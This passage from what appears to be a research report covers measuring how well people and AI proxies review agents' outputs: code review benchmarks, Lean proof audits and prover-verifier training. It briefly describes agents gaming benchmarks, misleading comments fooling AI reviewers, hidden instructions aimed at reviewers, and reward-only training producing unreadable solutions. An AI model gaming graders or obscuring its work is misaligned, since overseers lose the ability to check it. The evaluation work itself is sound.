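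Comparing the verdicts one by one exposes the problem. The person and the proxy agree on 20 of the 40 outputs, or 50%. Two reviewers who each caught 60% of errors at random would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

(0.50 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = −0.04

### Checking a proxy against people

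An evaluator can check a proxy in five steps:

1. Assemble a shared set of outputs from several agents, with planted errors, some of the agents' own errors, and sound controls.
2. Have the proxy and at least two people judge each output from the same evidence, without seeing one another's verdicts.
3. Calculate the agreement between proxy and person on individual outputs, and compare it with the agreement between two people.
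4. Rank the agents by people's catch rates and by the proxy's, and check that the order and the size of the gaps match. Do the same for over-rejection rates.
5. Repeat the check on a new sample whenever the proxy's model or an agent's model changes.

The comparison in step 3 is necessary because people also disagree with each other. If two people reach a kappa of only 0.3 on these outputs, a proxy that reaches 0.3 with each of them agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. Three agents are too few for step 4 because a random ranking of three is correct one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five agents.

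Step 5 is needed because a better model can still lose some abilities. Yang and colleagues found that some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed bugs that an older one had caught, with losses of 8.9% in some comparisons. Settings also affect detection, so the evaluator has to keep the proxy's instructions, tools and reasoning effort the same, along with the model. Raising one small model's effort from low to maximum increased its detection rate from about 36% to 57%. The evaluator also has to recheck the proxy when the agent changes, because the new version may make different mistakes, and people and the proxy may agree less about them.

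The most capable model may not be the best proxy for human reviewers, because if it catches nearly every error, all agents look equally reviewable. Lowering its effort can reduce the number of errors it catches to the human level, but it may still miss different errors than people do. Another option is to have a model predict how people will do instead of reviewing the output itself. In Wen and colleagues' program-repair experiment, GPT-4 predicted this well after seeing a few examples of real repairs.

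### How far AI and human reviewers agree

CRBugBench allows a rough estimate of agreement on real bugs, because people caught half of its 1,000 open-source bugs and missed the other half. For the best AI reviewer, the counts are:

| | AI found the bug | AI missed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| People caught it before the merge | 398 | 102 |
| People missed it | 321 | 179 |

People and AI together caught 82.1% of the bugs, which Yang and colleagues present as an opportunity for collaboration. The same results are discouraging for using AI as a proxy for human reviewers. People and AI either both caught or both missed 57.7% of the bugs, when chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is only about 0.15. The AI was only slightly less likely to catch the bugs that people missed than the ones they caught.

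The estimate has weaknesses. Different people reviewed each change, and a bug that one of them missed might have been easy for another. The researchers also collected the two halves in different ways, so the kinds of bugs may differ between them. It is hard to say how low 0.15 is without knowing how well two human reviewers would agree on these bugs.

People and AI may also miss bugs for different reasons. Across six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most of their misses came after they had opened the right file. A person with twenty minutes and a long diff may never reach that file. Using AI reviewers in place of people could therefore underestimate how much a large change hurts human review, even though size also lowers AI detection.

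### Benchmarks of AI reviewers

Several benchmarks score AI reviewers on past pull requests, and evaluators might use these scores to choose a proxy for human reviewers. For *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract the changes that human reviewers had asked for in 1,000 pull requests. Some of these needed no changes, so the benchmark can also expose false alarms. An AI grader checks whether a review covers each requested change, and its decisions match human judgment about 90% of the time. This agreement supports the grader, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer struggles with the same changes as people. Zeng and colleagues found that the review tools detected functional errors better than problems such as outdated documentation.

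*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns human review comments into tests. In its benchmark, c-CRAB, an AI reviewer comments on a pull request, a separate coding agent revises the code to follow the comments, and the tests check whether the revision fixed the problems the human reviewer had raised. Four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only about 40% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues observed that the tools often commented on different aspects of the code than the human reviewers did.

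Human comments make poor ground truth, partly because many of them don't concern faults. When Yang and colleagues sampled human comments for CRBugBench, only about one in ten described a real bug, even after automatic filters had removed the least suitable ones. Human comments are also incomplete, so an AI reviewer can lose credit for a valid finding that the original reviewers missed.

Matching comments by their wording is also unreliable. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person and Codex both warned that a function would crash on the input `[1]`. A standard measure of word overlap scored the pair 0 out of 100, and a measure of similarity in meaning scored it 55. Tests avoid this problem but can enforce one reviewer's preferred solution. In another example, a person and Claude Code both objected to a 200-character limit on a database field. The person wanted a field type with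 no limit, while Claude Code suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. Claude Code's review failed because the test required a field type with no limit. The person's solution was better, but a catch rate should still count Claude Code's review because it identified the problem.

A benchmark built from people's review comments contains only issues that people caught, so it can't show whether an AI reviewer misses the same issues that people miss. This is the most serious limitation of using such a benchmark to validate an AI reviewer as a proxy.

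*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, because it has no examples of what human reviewers catch. Its creators made 584 tasks by tracing bugs in SWE-bench back to the pull requests that had introduced them, and checked 174 of the tasks by hand. The original reviewers had let all of these bugs through.

CR-Bench is more useful for showing how much noise a more thorough review adds. An AI judge classifies every comment as a bug hit, another valid suggestion, or noise. On the 174 checked tasks, GPT-5.2 found 27.0% of the bugs in a single pass and 32.8% when told to keep looking for missed ones. The published rates imply that it found 10 more bugs (57 instead of 47) while its noise comments rose from about 216 to 379, or roughly 16 more for each extra bug. Newer models find far more bugs, but an AI reviewer's instructions can still raise or lower its catch rate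 and false alarms together, so an evaluator should check both against human reviewers.

### People who start from an AI's review

Some teams give human reviewers an AI's review to start from. Yang and colleagues warn against trusting such reviews too much and cite a controlled study, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. In the study, 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted problems. They had either no AI review, a review written by GPT-4, or a complete list of the planted problems that the researchers presented as an AI's work. Each condition had 24 reviews.

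| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems already listed | none | 42% on average | all |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had listed and found few of the planted ones it had missed. Their comments were concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had pointed out. They reported more problems in total, but most of the extra ones were minor. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as the most serious, and GPT-4's review did not help people find more of them. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

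The experiment's data show neither a gain nor a loss in detection from the AI review, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the result when it calls the review counterproductive. The experiment was also small, and a 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted problem runs from about half to double. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the results with the complete review show that people would catch more problems if the AI caught more. But they would still tend to miss what the AI misses, so their catch rate would mostly measure the AI's performance. People in a validation study should therefore give their verdicts before they see the proxy's.

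### The case against routine human review

All of this treats human judgment as the standard that a proxy has to match. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, challenges that standard with three arguments:

- Agents can serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost.
- Having people review code that agents write gives false assurance. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so reviewers approve it without real scrutiny, while the queue grows with the agents' output.
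- Human review takes 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organizations, and it adds less as AI reviewers catch more.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

In two of the experiments described earlier, people missed more than half of the defects, which supports part of the second argument. But low human catch rates justify switching to AI reviewers only if they catch more defects in the same outputs without rejecting much more good work. Monperrus presents no new experiment comparing the two, and much of the paper's evidence is about how well agents write code.

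Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make. One proposal for catching missed defects requires several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change is approved. CRBugBench partly tests whether using different models helps. Combining reviews from three different models raised detection by 1.2 percentage points for bugs that people had caught and 3.8 points for those they had missed. Combining three reviews from one model raised it by 2.4 and 4.6 points, so using different models brought no extra benefit. The benchmark doesn't test models on code written by models from their own family, where variety might help more.

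*Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) also argues for less human review, but on the grounds that review comes too late. Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wants teams to discuss alternatives before building one, teach junior engineers by working alongside them, and automate any check that a program can make reliably. People would then review only exceptional changes, such as those that cross a security boundary or that the team feels unsure about. Laycock also rejects an AI that imitates the human reviewer, because it would preserve a process that the team should question.

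### What people get from reviewing

Laycock was answering *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), published a month earlier. Houck, who works at the developer-productivity company DX, argues that finding defects was never the only purpose of review, which also spreads knowledge of the system, builds shared ownership and shows junior engineers how experienced ones think. Houck accepts automatic review of low-risk changes, citing Meta's RADAR as a careful example, but wants the time saved to go into better human review of the rest. Both Houck and Laycock want engineers to understand their systems, but they disagree about whether reading finished changes is a good way to do that.

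Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, provide evidence from one large software company, where they interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 survey responses. A subset of 322 respondents compared review now with review before AI-assisted coding:

| Change in code review | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It focuses more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
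| It feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| It is less useful for learning new ways to code | 50% | 28% |
| It is less useful for keeping up with the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. These answers partly support both Houck and Laycock. Some of the benefits Houck wants to protect are already fading even where people still review, which favors Laycock's advice to teach in other ways. But many developers still rely on review to keep track of what is changing. One interviewee called it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product."

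The survey also casts doubt on whether AI review will clear the review backlog. Among all respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, but none of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to it. Most said that AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. These are opinions from the 9% of invited developers who responded, and Newman and colleagues did not measure how many defects reviewers caught.

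The dispute is partly about goals that a catch rate doesn't measure. A team could find that an AI reviewer catches more defects than its staff do, and still keep human review so that the staff know their own system. For a benchmark, the standard depends on who will accept or reject the work. If people will, an AI reviewer standing in for them has to match their judgments, including their mistakes.

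### If the reviewer is always a model

Reviewability is defined relative to a particular reviewer, so it still has a meaning when no person reviews the output. The reviewer is then a specific model with fixed instructions, tools and budget, and a review takes money and computing time instead of a person's hours. Nobody has to validate the model as a stand-in for people, because its own verdict determines what gets merged, but someone still has to establish independently which outputs are defective.

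If AI reviewers replaced people, the same output's reviewability would change with each new reviewer model. The features that make an output hard to review would also change. Dense code might stop being a problem, while missing project knowledge could become a bigger one. In the private repositories that Yang and colleagues tested, 22.8% of bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in open-source projects. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the AI reviewers' lower performance on the private repositories. An agent could help an AI reviewer by pointing it to the project rules and distant files that a change depends on.

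Misleading text would be a greater danger. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked as intended. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. An evaluator should therefore plant the same error with an accurate description, a false one and none at all, and report how far the catch rate falls.

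An AI reviewer also catches fewer errors if the agent has already checked its work with the same model. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors run an AI review first, and one manager they interviewed asks the team to do so and then asks an AI the same question again. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and the reviewer model would catch 70 of those. If the agent runs that model first and correctly fixes everything it finds, 30 defective changes remain, all of which the model has already missed. The agent's success rate rises from 90% to 97%, but when the same model reviews the work again, its catch rate falls from 70% to nearly zero. The final reviewer needs to catch errors that the agent's own check misses, and the evaluator has to measure the reviewer's catch rate on those errors.

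Under both Monperrus's and Laycock's proposals, people would still judge the riskiest and least familiar changes. A benchmark would therefore need to measure how well people review such changes, because their catch rate on routine work would be a poor guide.

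## Building one benchmark for success and reviewability, for code and other outputs

No published benchmark appears to score agents on both success and how well people can judge their work. Most of the parts exist, though, and an evaluator could combine them into a benchmark for code. The same design works for proofs, calculations and research reports if the reviewer's task changes to suit the output.

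### What existing benchmarks supply

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) compares seven code review datasets, including both versions of CR-Bench, on whether they have changes with several separate edits, the full pull request, problem categories, and verifiable defects. Only CR-Bench has all four. The comparison has no column for how people did on the same changes, because these datasets test automatic reviewers.

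The closest match that uses human reviewers is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainer study described earlier. For proofs, the developers of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, run a leaderboard called lean-eval.

| Benchmark or study | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks, hidden tests, merged human fixes | Any reviewer's judgment |
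| METR's maintainer study | Blind verdicts, review times, human-written controls | Planted errors, so no catch rate |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers' standards as an automatic grader | Grades for descriptions, people's verdicts on each patch |
| AtomicCommitBench | Automatic scores for how agents divide a change | Evidence that better divisions help people |
| CRBugBench | 1,800 changes, each with a confirmed bug | Sound changes, timed human reviews |
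| SWR-Bench | Pull requests with and without requested changes | Bugs that the original reviewers missed |
| Kaufman and Murali's experiment | People's catch and over-rejection rates | Whole changes written by agents |
| lean-eval | Reviewed problem statements, automatic proof checking | Any test of human readers |

### Assembling the benchmark

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two agents on 300 coding tasks. The tasks should be recent issues from many projects, including the security-sensitive and unfamiliar work that people are most likely to keep reviewing. Each task needs a snapshot of the project, hidden tests, a reference solution, and a list of required parts to make omissions visible.

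The evaluator then recruits one fixed pool of reviewers to judge both agents' work with the same instructions, tools and time limit. Reviewers vary a lot in strictness. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, and a pool that accepted 85% would make any agent with similar work look about 25% more mergeable.

METR's procedure has two features worth copying. Maintainers reviewed patches in waves, and no issue appeared twice within a wave, so they didn't directly compare two solutions to the same problem. METR also paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality, which rewards care rather than speed.

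The expensive measurements cover fewer outputs than the cheap ones:

| Layer | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | All 600 outputs | Computing time |
| Size, unneeded edits, decomposition, claims in the description | All 600 outputs | Computing time and some AI grading |
| AI reviewer | All 600 outputs | About $1,800 |
| Human review of ordinary outputs | 156 from each agent | 104 hours |
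| Human review of planted errors | 40 errors, each in both agents' work | 104 hours |

The AI reviewer's cost is based on the $2.97 per change that Yang and colleagues paid. The human hours are based on 52 reviewers, the number needed in the earlier calculation to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 45%. Each reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of twelve outputs, all from different tasks. Six are ordinary outputs and six contain a planted error, split evenly between the agents.

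The ordinary outputs must be a random sample. If the evaluator sent people only the outputs that the AI reviewer had flagged, the results wouldn't represent the agent's work as a whole.

Review time and the over-rejection rate should come from the ordinary outputs alone. If 80% of an agent's outputs are acceptable, about 125 of its 156 ordinary reviews measure over-rejection, and a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. Only about 31 reviews would involve the agent's own defects, so the catch rate for those would have a margin of about 17 points. The planted errors give a more precise comparison between the agents. However, about 60% of the outputs in this design are defective, so the catch rates for planted errors and for the agents' own defects will probably both be higher than they would be at work.

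An evaluator can't keep the same pool of reviewers indefinitely, because some leave and the rest learn what to expect. When new reviewers join, the evaluator can first give them a fixed set of outputs that earlier reviewers judged. If the two groups' acceptance rates differ by more than chance would explain, the new results belong in a separate series.

### Reviewer minutes per correct accepted output

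The score sheet needs a measure of what a team gets for its reviewers' time. It can use the formula given earlier, t / [s(1 − o)], which gives the minutes of review for each correct output that reviewers accept.

For two invented agents, P and Q, the formula gives about 14 minutes of reviewing time per useful result for P (10 / (0.80 × 0.90)) and about 33 minutes for Q (25 / (0.85 × 0.90)). Q succeeds more often but takes more than twice as much reviewing time for each useful result.

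| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, s | 80% | 85% |
| Over-rejection rate, o | 10% | 10% |
| Minutes per review, t | 10 | 25 |
| Reviewer minutes per correct accepted output | 14 | 33 |
| Catch rate, c | 30% | 80% |
| Defective share of accepted work | 16.3% | 3.8% |

The last two rows are needed because careless review lowers the minutes per correct output. A reviewer who approved everything after one minute would need only 1.25 minutes per correct output from agent P.

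METR also asked its maintainers how long they would have needed to write a proper change from scratch. If they would have needed 30 minutes per task, reviewing agent Q's work would take more of their time per useful change than writing the change themselves. This comparison is slightly biased against Q, since somebody would have to review the handwritten change too.

### Why one weighted score is misleading

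A leaderboard needs an order, and the obvious way to get one is to combine the rows into a single score. The combination requires a decision about how bad an accepted defect is. Let D be the number of minutes a team later loses to each one. The total cost of a correct accepted output is then

[t + (1 − s)(1 − c)D] / [s(1 − o)]

For agents P and Q this gives:

| Later cost of one accepted defect | Agent P | Agent Q |
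|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 min | 34 min |
| 2 hours | 37 min | 37 min |
| 10 hours | 131 min | 56 min |

A team that writes throwaway scripts should choose P, and a team that runs a payment system should choose Q. Fixing the value of D in advance would decide the winner for both teams. Choosing weights for an average of success and catch rate involves the same decision, but it is harder to see because the weights don't correspond to any actual loss.

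A single score also hides how uncertain its parts are. In the design above, the success rate is estimated from 300 outputs per agent, and the catch rate on native defects from about 31. Benchmark publishers could reasonably reply that readers will rank agents by something, and will look only at success if shown six rows. One remedy is to publish the rows with their intervals and let readers enter their own D. If one agent is clearly better on every row, it ranks first whatever the weights are.

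### How scores are gamed or go stale

| What goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent finds the project's own fix | Delete later history, restrict internet access, inspect the logs |
| The agent shortens the diff by dropping features or writing dense code | Compare sizes only among successful outputs, and read the shortest |
| The agent lists so many findings or warnings that one is bound to be right | Count the items, and score the first few separately |
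| The description persuades an AI grader | Grade again without it, and compare with people's verdicts |
| The answer key is wrong | Have experts examine disputed verdicts and a sample of undisputed ones |
| Tasks leak into training data | Add new tasks, and compare scores on old and new |
| Better agent software raises scores | Number the versions and rerun older models |
| Reviewers recognize the planted errors | Give nobody the same error twice |

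Long lists are a problem when the output is a set of findings, such as a security audit. In CRBugBench, the first comment from Claude Opus 5 matched 48.3% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, and its first ten comments matched 86.0%. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports the share of tasks in which the first finding is the right one, and also the number of findings per task, because a developer has to read each one.

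Benchmark answer keys often contain mistakes, and one round of checking won't find them all. *PROBE* (2026) tests whether agents find bugs in whole repositories. When its creators audited their list of 2,457 known bugs, an AI agent rejected 8.5% as incorrect. The creators then labelled 100 of the bugs by hand without seeing the agent's verdicts. Of those 100, they rejected 12 and the agent had rejected 17, but both rejected only six of the same bugs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* reviews of eight benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI, which verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

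OpenAI gave leaked tasks as one reason for doubting SWE-bench Verified, according to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026). Changes in the test setup are harder for an outsider to notice. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models, their working environments and their token limits, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores for the same models improved significantly. Epoch re-evaluated key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results.

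### Machine-checked proofs

Lean lets mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, a reviewer can know that the theorem holds without following the argument. The reviewer still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The attempted statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because no proof of the statement will compile, but it is more dangerous to misstate a hard theorem as an easier true one, which Lean will let someone prove.

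Anthropic's result on the invariant subspace problem, released on December 2, 2026, shows how a reviewer can handle this. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend the lengths and angles of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space (a rule that moves its points in a regular way) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

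Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) first checked which kind of space the Lean statement uses. In the 1980s, Enflo and Read had already built counterexamples on Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but not necessarily of angle. If the statement had used Banach spaces instead of the Hilbert spaces in the problem, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of an old result. The auditors expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

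The auditors also deliberately removed the requirement that the subspace be closed. This makes the theorem false, because every operator on such a space has an invariant subspace that need not be closed. Lean rejected the proof, as it should. This test uses the same idea as a planted error, with the proof checker as the reviewer.

The audit then examined how the proof was checked. The proof relies on only three standard axioms, and three separate checkers accepted it. Using more than one checker is worthwhile because checkers can have bugs too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean that let an invalid proof appear as checked. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Anthropic's release uses 4.34.1, which came after the fix.

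For a checked proof, the counterpart of diff size is the amount of code a reader must trust to understand the statement. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that human experts have already checked, so the relevant number is what the statement needs beyond it. Xena supplies the figures for the last two rows:

| Statement | Definitions to check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Invariant subspace result, as the auditors restated it | None |
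| Classification of finite simple groups, proved by the company Axiom's system | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but not against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

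Formal statements sometimes fall short of the paper they accompany. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By Xena's count in November, the code for about 38 of 290 results (13%) does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

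OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the checked papers are safer. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six.

To measure how reviewable an agent's formal statements are, an evaluator can give mathematicians the informal problem and the Lean statement, with a time limit. Some statements would be faithful and others subtly weaker, for instance because they add an assumption or cover only low dimensions. The weaker statements should still be true, because Lean itself catches false ones.

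Reviewing a proof also requires the time and equipment to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains about 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a machine provided by Anthropic with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A reviewer with a laptop would have had to trust someone else's report that it compiled.

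Readers can also accept a theorem without understanding why it is true. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof was released as millions of lines of Lean, filling more than 250,000 pages, with no written paper. A reader can check the statement and rerun the code, but can't learn the argument from a release like that. For the invariant subspace result, the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a readable walkthrough of the construction. To measure understanding, an evaluator should ask readers questions about the argument, as with explanations of code.

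### Calculations without a formal check

Most scientific calculations have no equivalent of Lean, so a benchmark usually compares the final answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The benchmark turned symbolic answers into numbers that an agent could not easily guess, so that grading could be automatic. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

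Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had written the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answers matched. If someone had tested reviewers with the first answer key, a physicist who accepted Astra's correct answer would have been counted as missing a defect. Checking only the disputed answers is not quite enough, because that would miss any mistake that the agent and the expert both made.

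Two of the prompts did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues adjusted the answer key to allow the conventions they had observed. They ran each agent only once in each condition, so small differences in score may be due to chance. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found grading problems in other leading physics benchmarks when experts regraded them.

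A correct final number doesn't make the work behind it reviewable. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest models exceeded 95% accuracy, but models sometimes reached the right answer with reasoning that did not support it. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded solutions by subquestion and found conceptual errors and missing arguments even when the models had tools. A physicist who receives such a solution in ordinary research has no answer key and must rely on the derivation or redo the calculation. If the agent's run cost $3 and an expert needs a day to check the solution, nearly all the cost is the expert's time.

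A benchmark should therefore score the answer and the derivation separately, then measure whether people can find mistakes in the derivation. Some of the failures in TheoPhysEval would be good mistakes to plant. In one problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged in four dimensions. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 used the initial data from a related paper instead of the data in the prompt. An evaluator could put each of these mistakes into a correct solution and give physicists from a neighboring specialty an hour to review it. Half of them could also receive a script that reproduces the result, to test whether it helps them find more mistakes or only makes them more confident.

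### Research reports

In a research report, citations take the place of tests. A citation gives the reader a place to check a claim, but the source may not support it. An evaluator can compare each claim with its cited source, just as they would compare each claim in a change description with the diff. The evaluator should also mark the claims that the report's conclusions depend on, list which of those have no citation, and record how long each check took.

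Suppose a report makes 40 claims and cites sources for 30 of them, and the sources support 24. Its citations are 80% accurate, but only 60% of its claims are backed by a cited source. An agent could raise its citation accuracy by citing sources only for its safest claims, so the score sheet should include both numbers. If a reader needs three minutes per citation, checking all 30 takes an hour and a half. An agent that names the page and passage could reduce that time considerably, and an evaluator would see the saving in the recorded times.

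The evaluator can plant errors here too, by changing a figure, removing a qualification such as "in mice," or replacing a source with another on the same topic that doesn't contain the claim. Readers who only confirm that a link opens and looks relevant will miss all three, so the catch rate shows how many readers check more than that.

A report can be poor even when all its citations are accurate. Epoch AI has tested models for this broader kind of quality, using tasks from its own work. In the October round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. The two leading models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers the November round, Hong (2026) found that none of six models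 met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better human work. If an evaluator used one of these models as a proxy reviewer for reports, the model would probably accept too many of them, at least when it had written them itself.

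Epoch's test measures success, and its expert grading takes more work than the grading in most benchmarks. To measure reviewability too, Epoch could give the graded outputs to other employees with a time limit and ask which ones they would publish. But since every output fell short of the employee standard, a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad output. To test whether reviewers can also recognize good work, Epoch would need to mix in reports by its own staff, with the authors' names removed.

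## Whether training for success makes outputs harder to review

Developers train many current models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass or the final answer is right, clarity doesn't affect it, so outputs could become harder to review while success rises. This happened in an experiment on mathematics solutions, though later work suggests that developers can avoid much of the decline in reviewability. The evidence on agents' code changes is much more limited.

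### What a trade-off would mean

A developer could test for a trade-off by training two copies of one model with the same data and computing time, one for success alone and the other for success and reviewability. If the second copy succeeds less often, the difference is how much success the developer gives up for reviewability at that level of capability. Comparing two different agents can't measure this, because the more capable agent may both succeed more often and produce outputs that are easier to review.

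Suppose training could turn a model into any of these three versions (the figures are invented):

| Version | Success rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dense solutions | 85% | 40% |
| Plain solutions | 80% | 70% |
| Plain solutions with every step justified | 72% | 80% |

A developer who wants only success would choose the dense version. If reviewers must catch at least 60% of errors, the best remaining version succeeds 80% of the time. If they must catch 75%, it succeeds 72% of the time. A stricter requirement removes versions from the list and never adds one, so the best success rate left can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. If s(m) is the success rate of version m and c(m) its catch rate, the best success rate available when reviewers must catch at least a share k is

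S(k) = max { s(m) : c(m) ≥ k }

The developer gives up S(0) − S(k) in success, which papers on this subject call the legibility tax because they use "legibility" for the reviewability of a written solution. In the example, the tax is 5 percentage points for k = 60% and 13 points for k = 75%. It is never negative by this definition.

However, a measured tax can be negative, because training doesn't always find the best version of a model. A model rewarded only for success may learn a poor method, and requiring it to show clear steps could lead it to a better one. A measured tax can also be too large, for instance if the developer tuned the checkable version less carefully.

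The true tax can be zero if the model solves the problem first and then writes the presentation. In the example, it could work in the dense style and then rewrite its solution plainly. That adds a fourth version, with 85% success and a 70% catch rate, and removes the tax for k = 60%. This works only if the rewrite keeps the answer and the plain version is easier to check. It also takes extra computing time.

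### Solutions trained only to be correct

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this question in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

Researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

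The researchers then showed solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was valid, without calculators or scratch paper. The contractors reliably told right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from before the training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later stages. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where review matters most.

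In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so their accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of right solutions they accepted. A fall in accuracy could therefore mean that they missed more errors, rejected more right solutions, or both.

The time limit probably made the effect larger. A contractor with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a solution that works through the problem three times, while someone with ten minutes might judge it well. Such a solution is still harder to review for a team whose reviewers are short of time, but a simple length limit might have prevented part of the problem.

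### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep solutions checkable while accuracy improved. They call the model that writes solutions the prover, and a much smaller model that scores them the verifier. Their definition of checkability has two parts:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a prover of the same model family that is trying to fool it.

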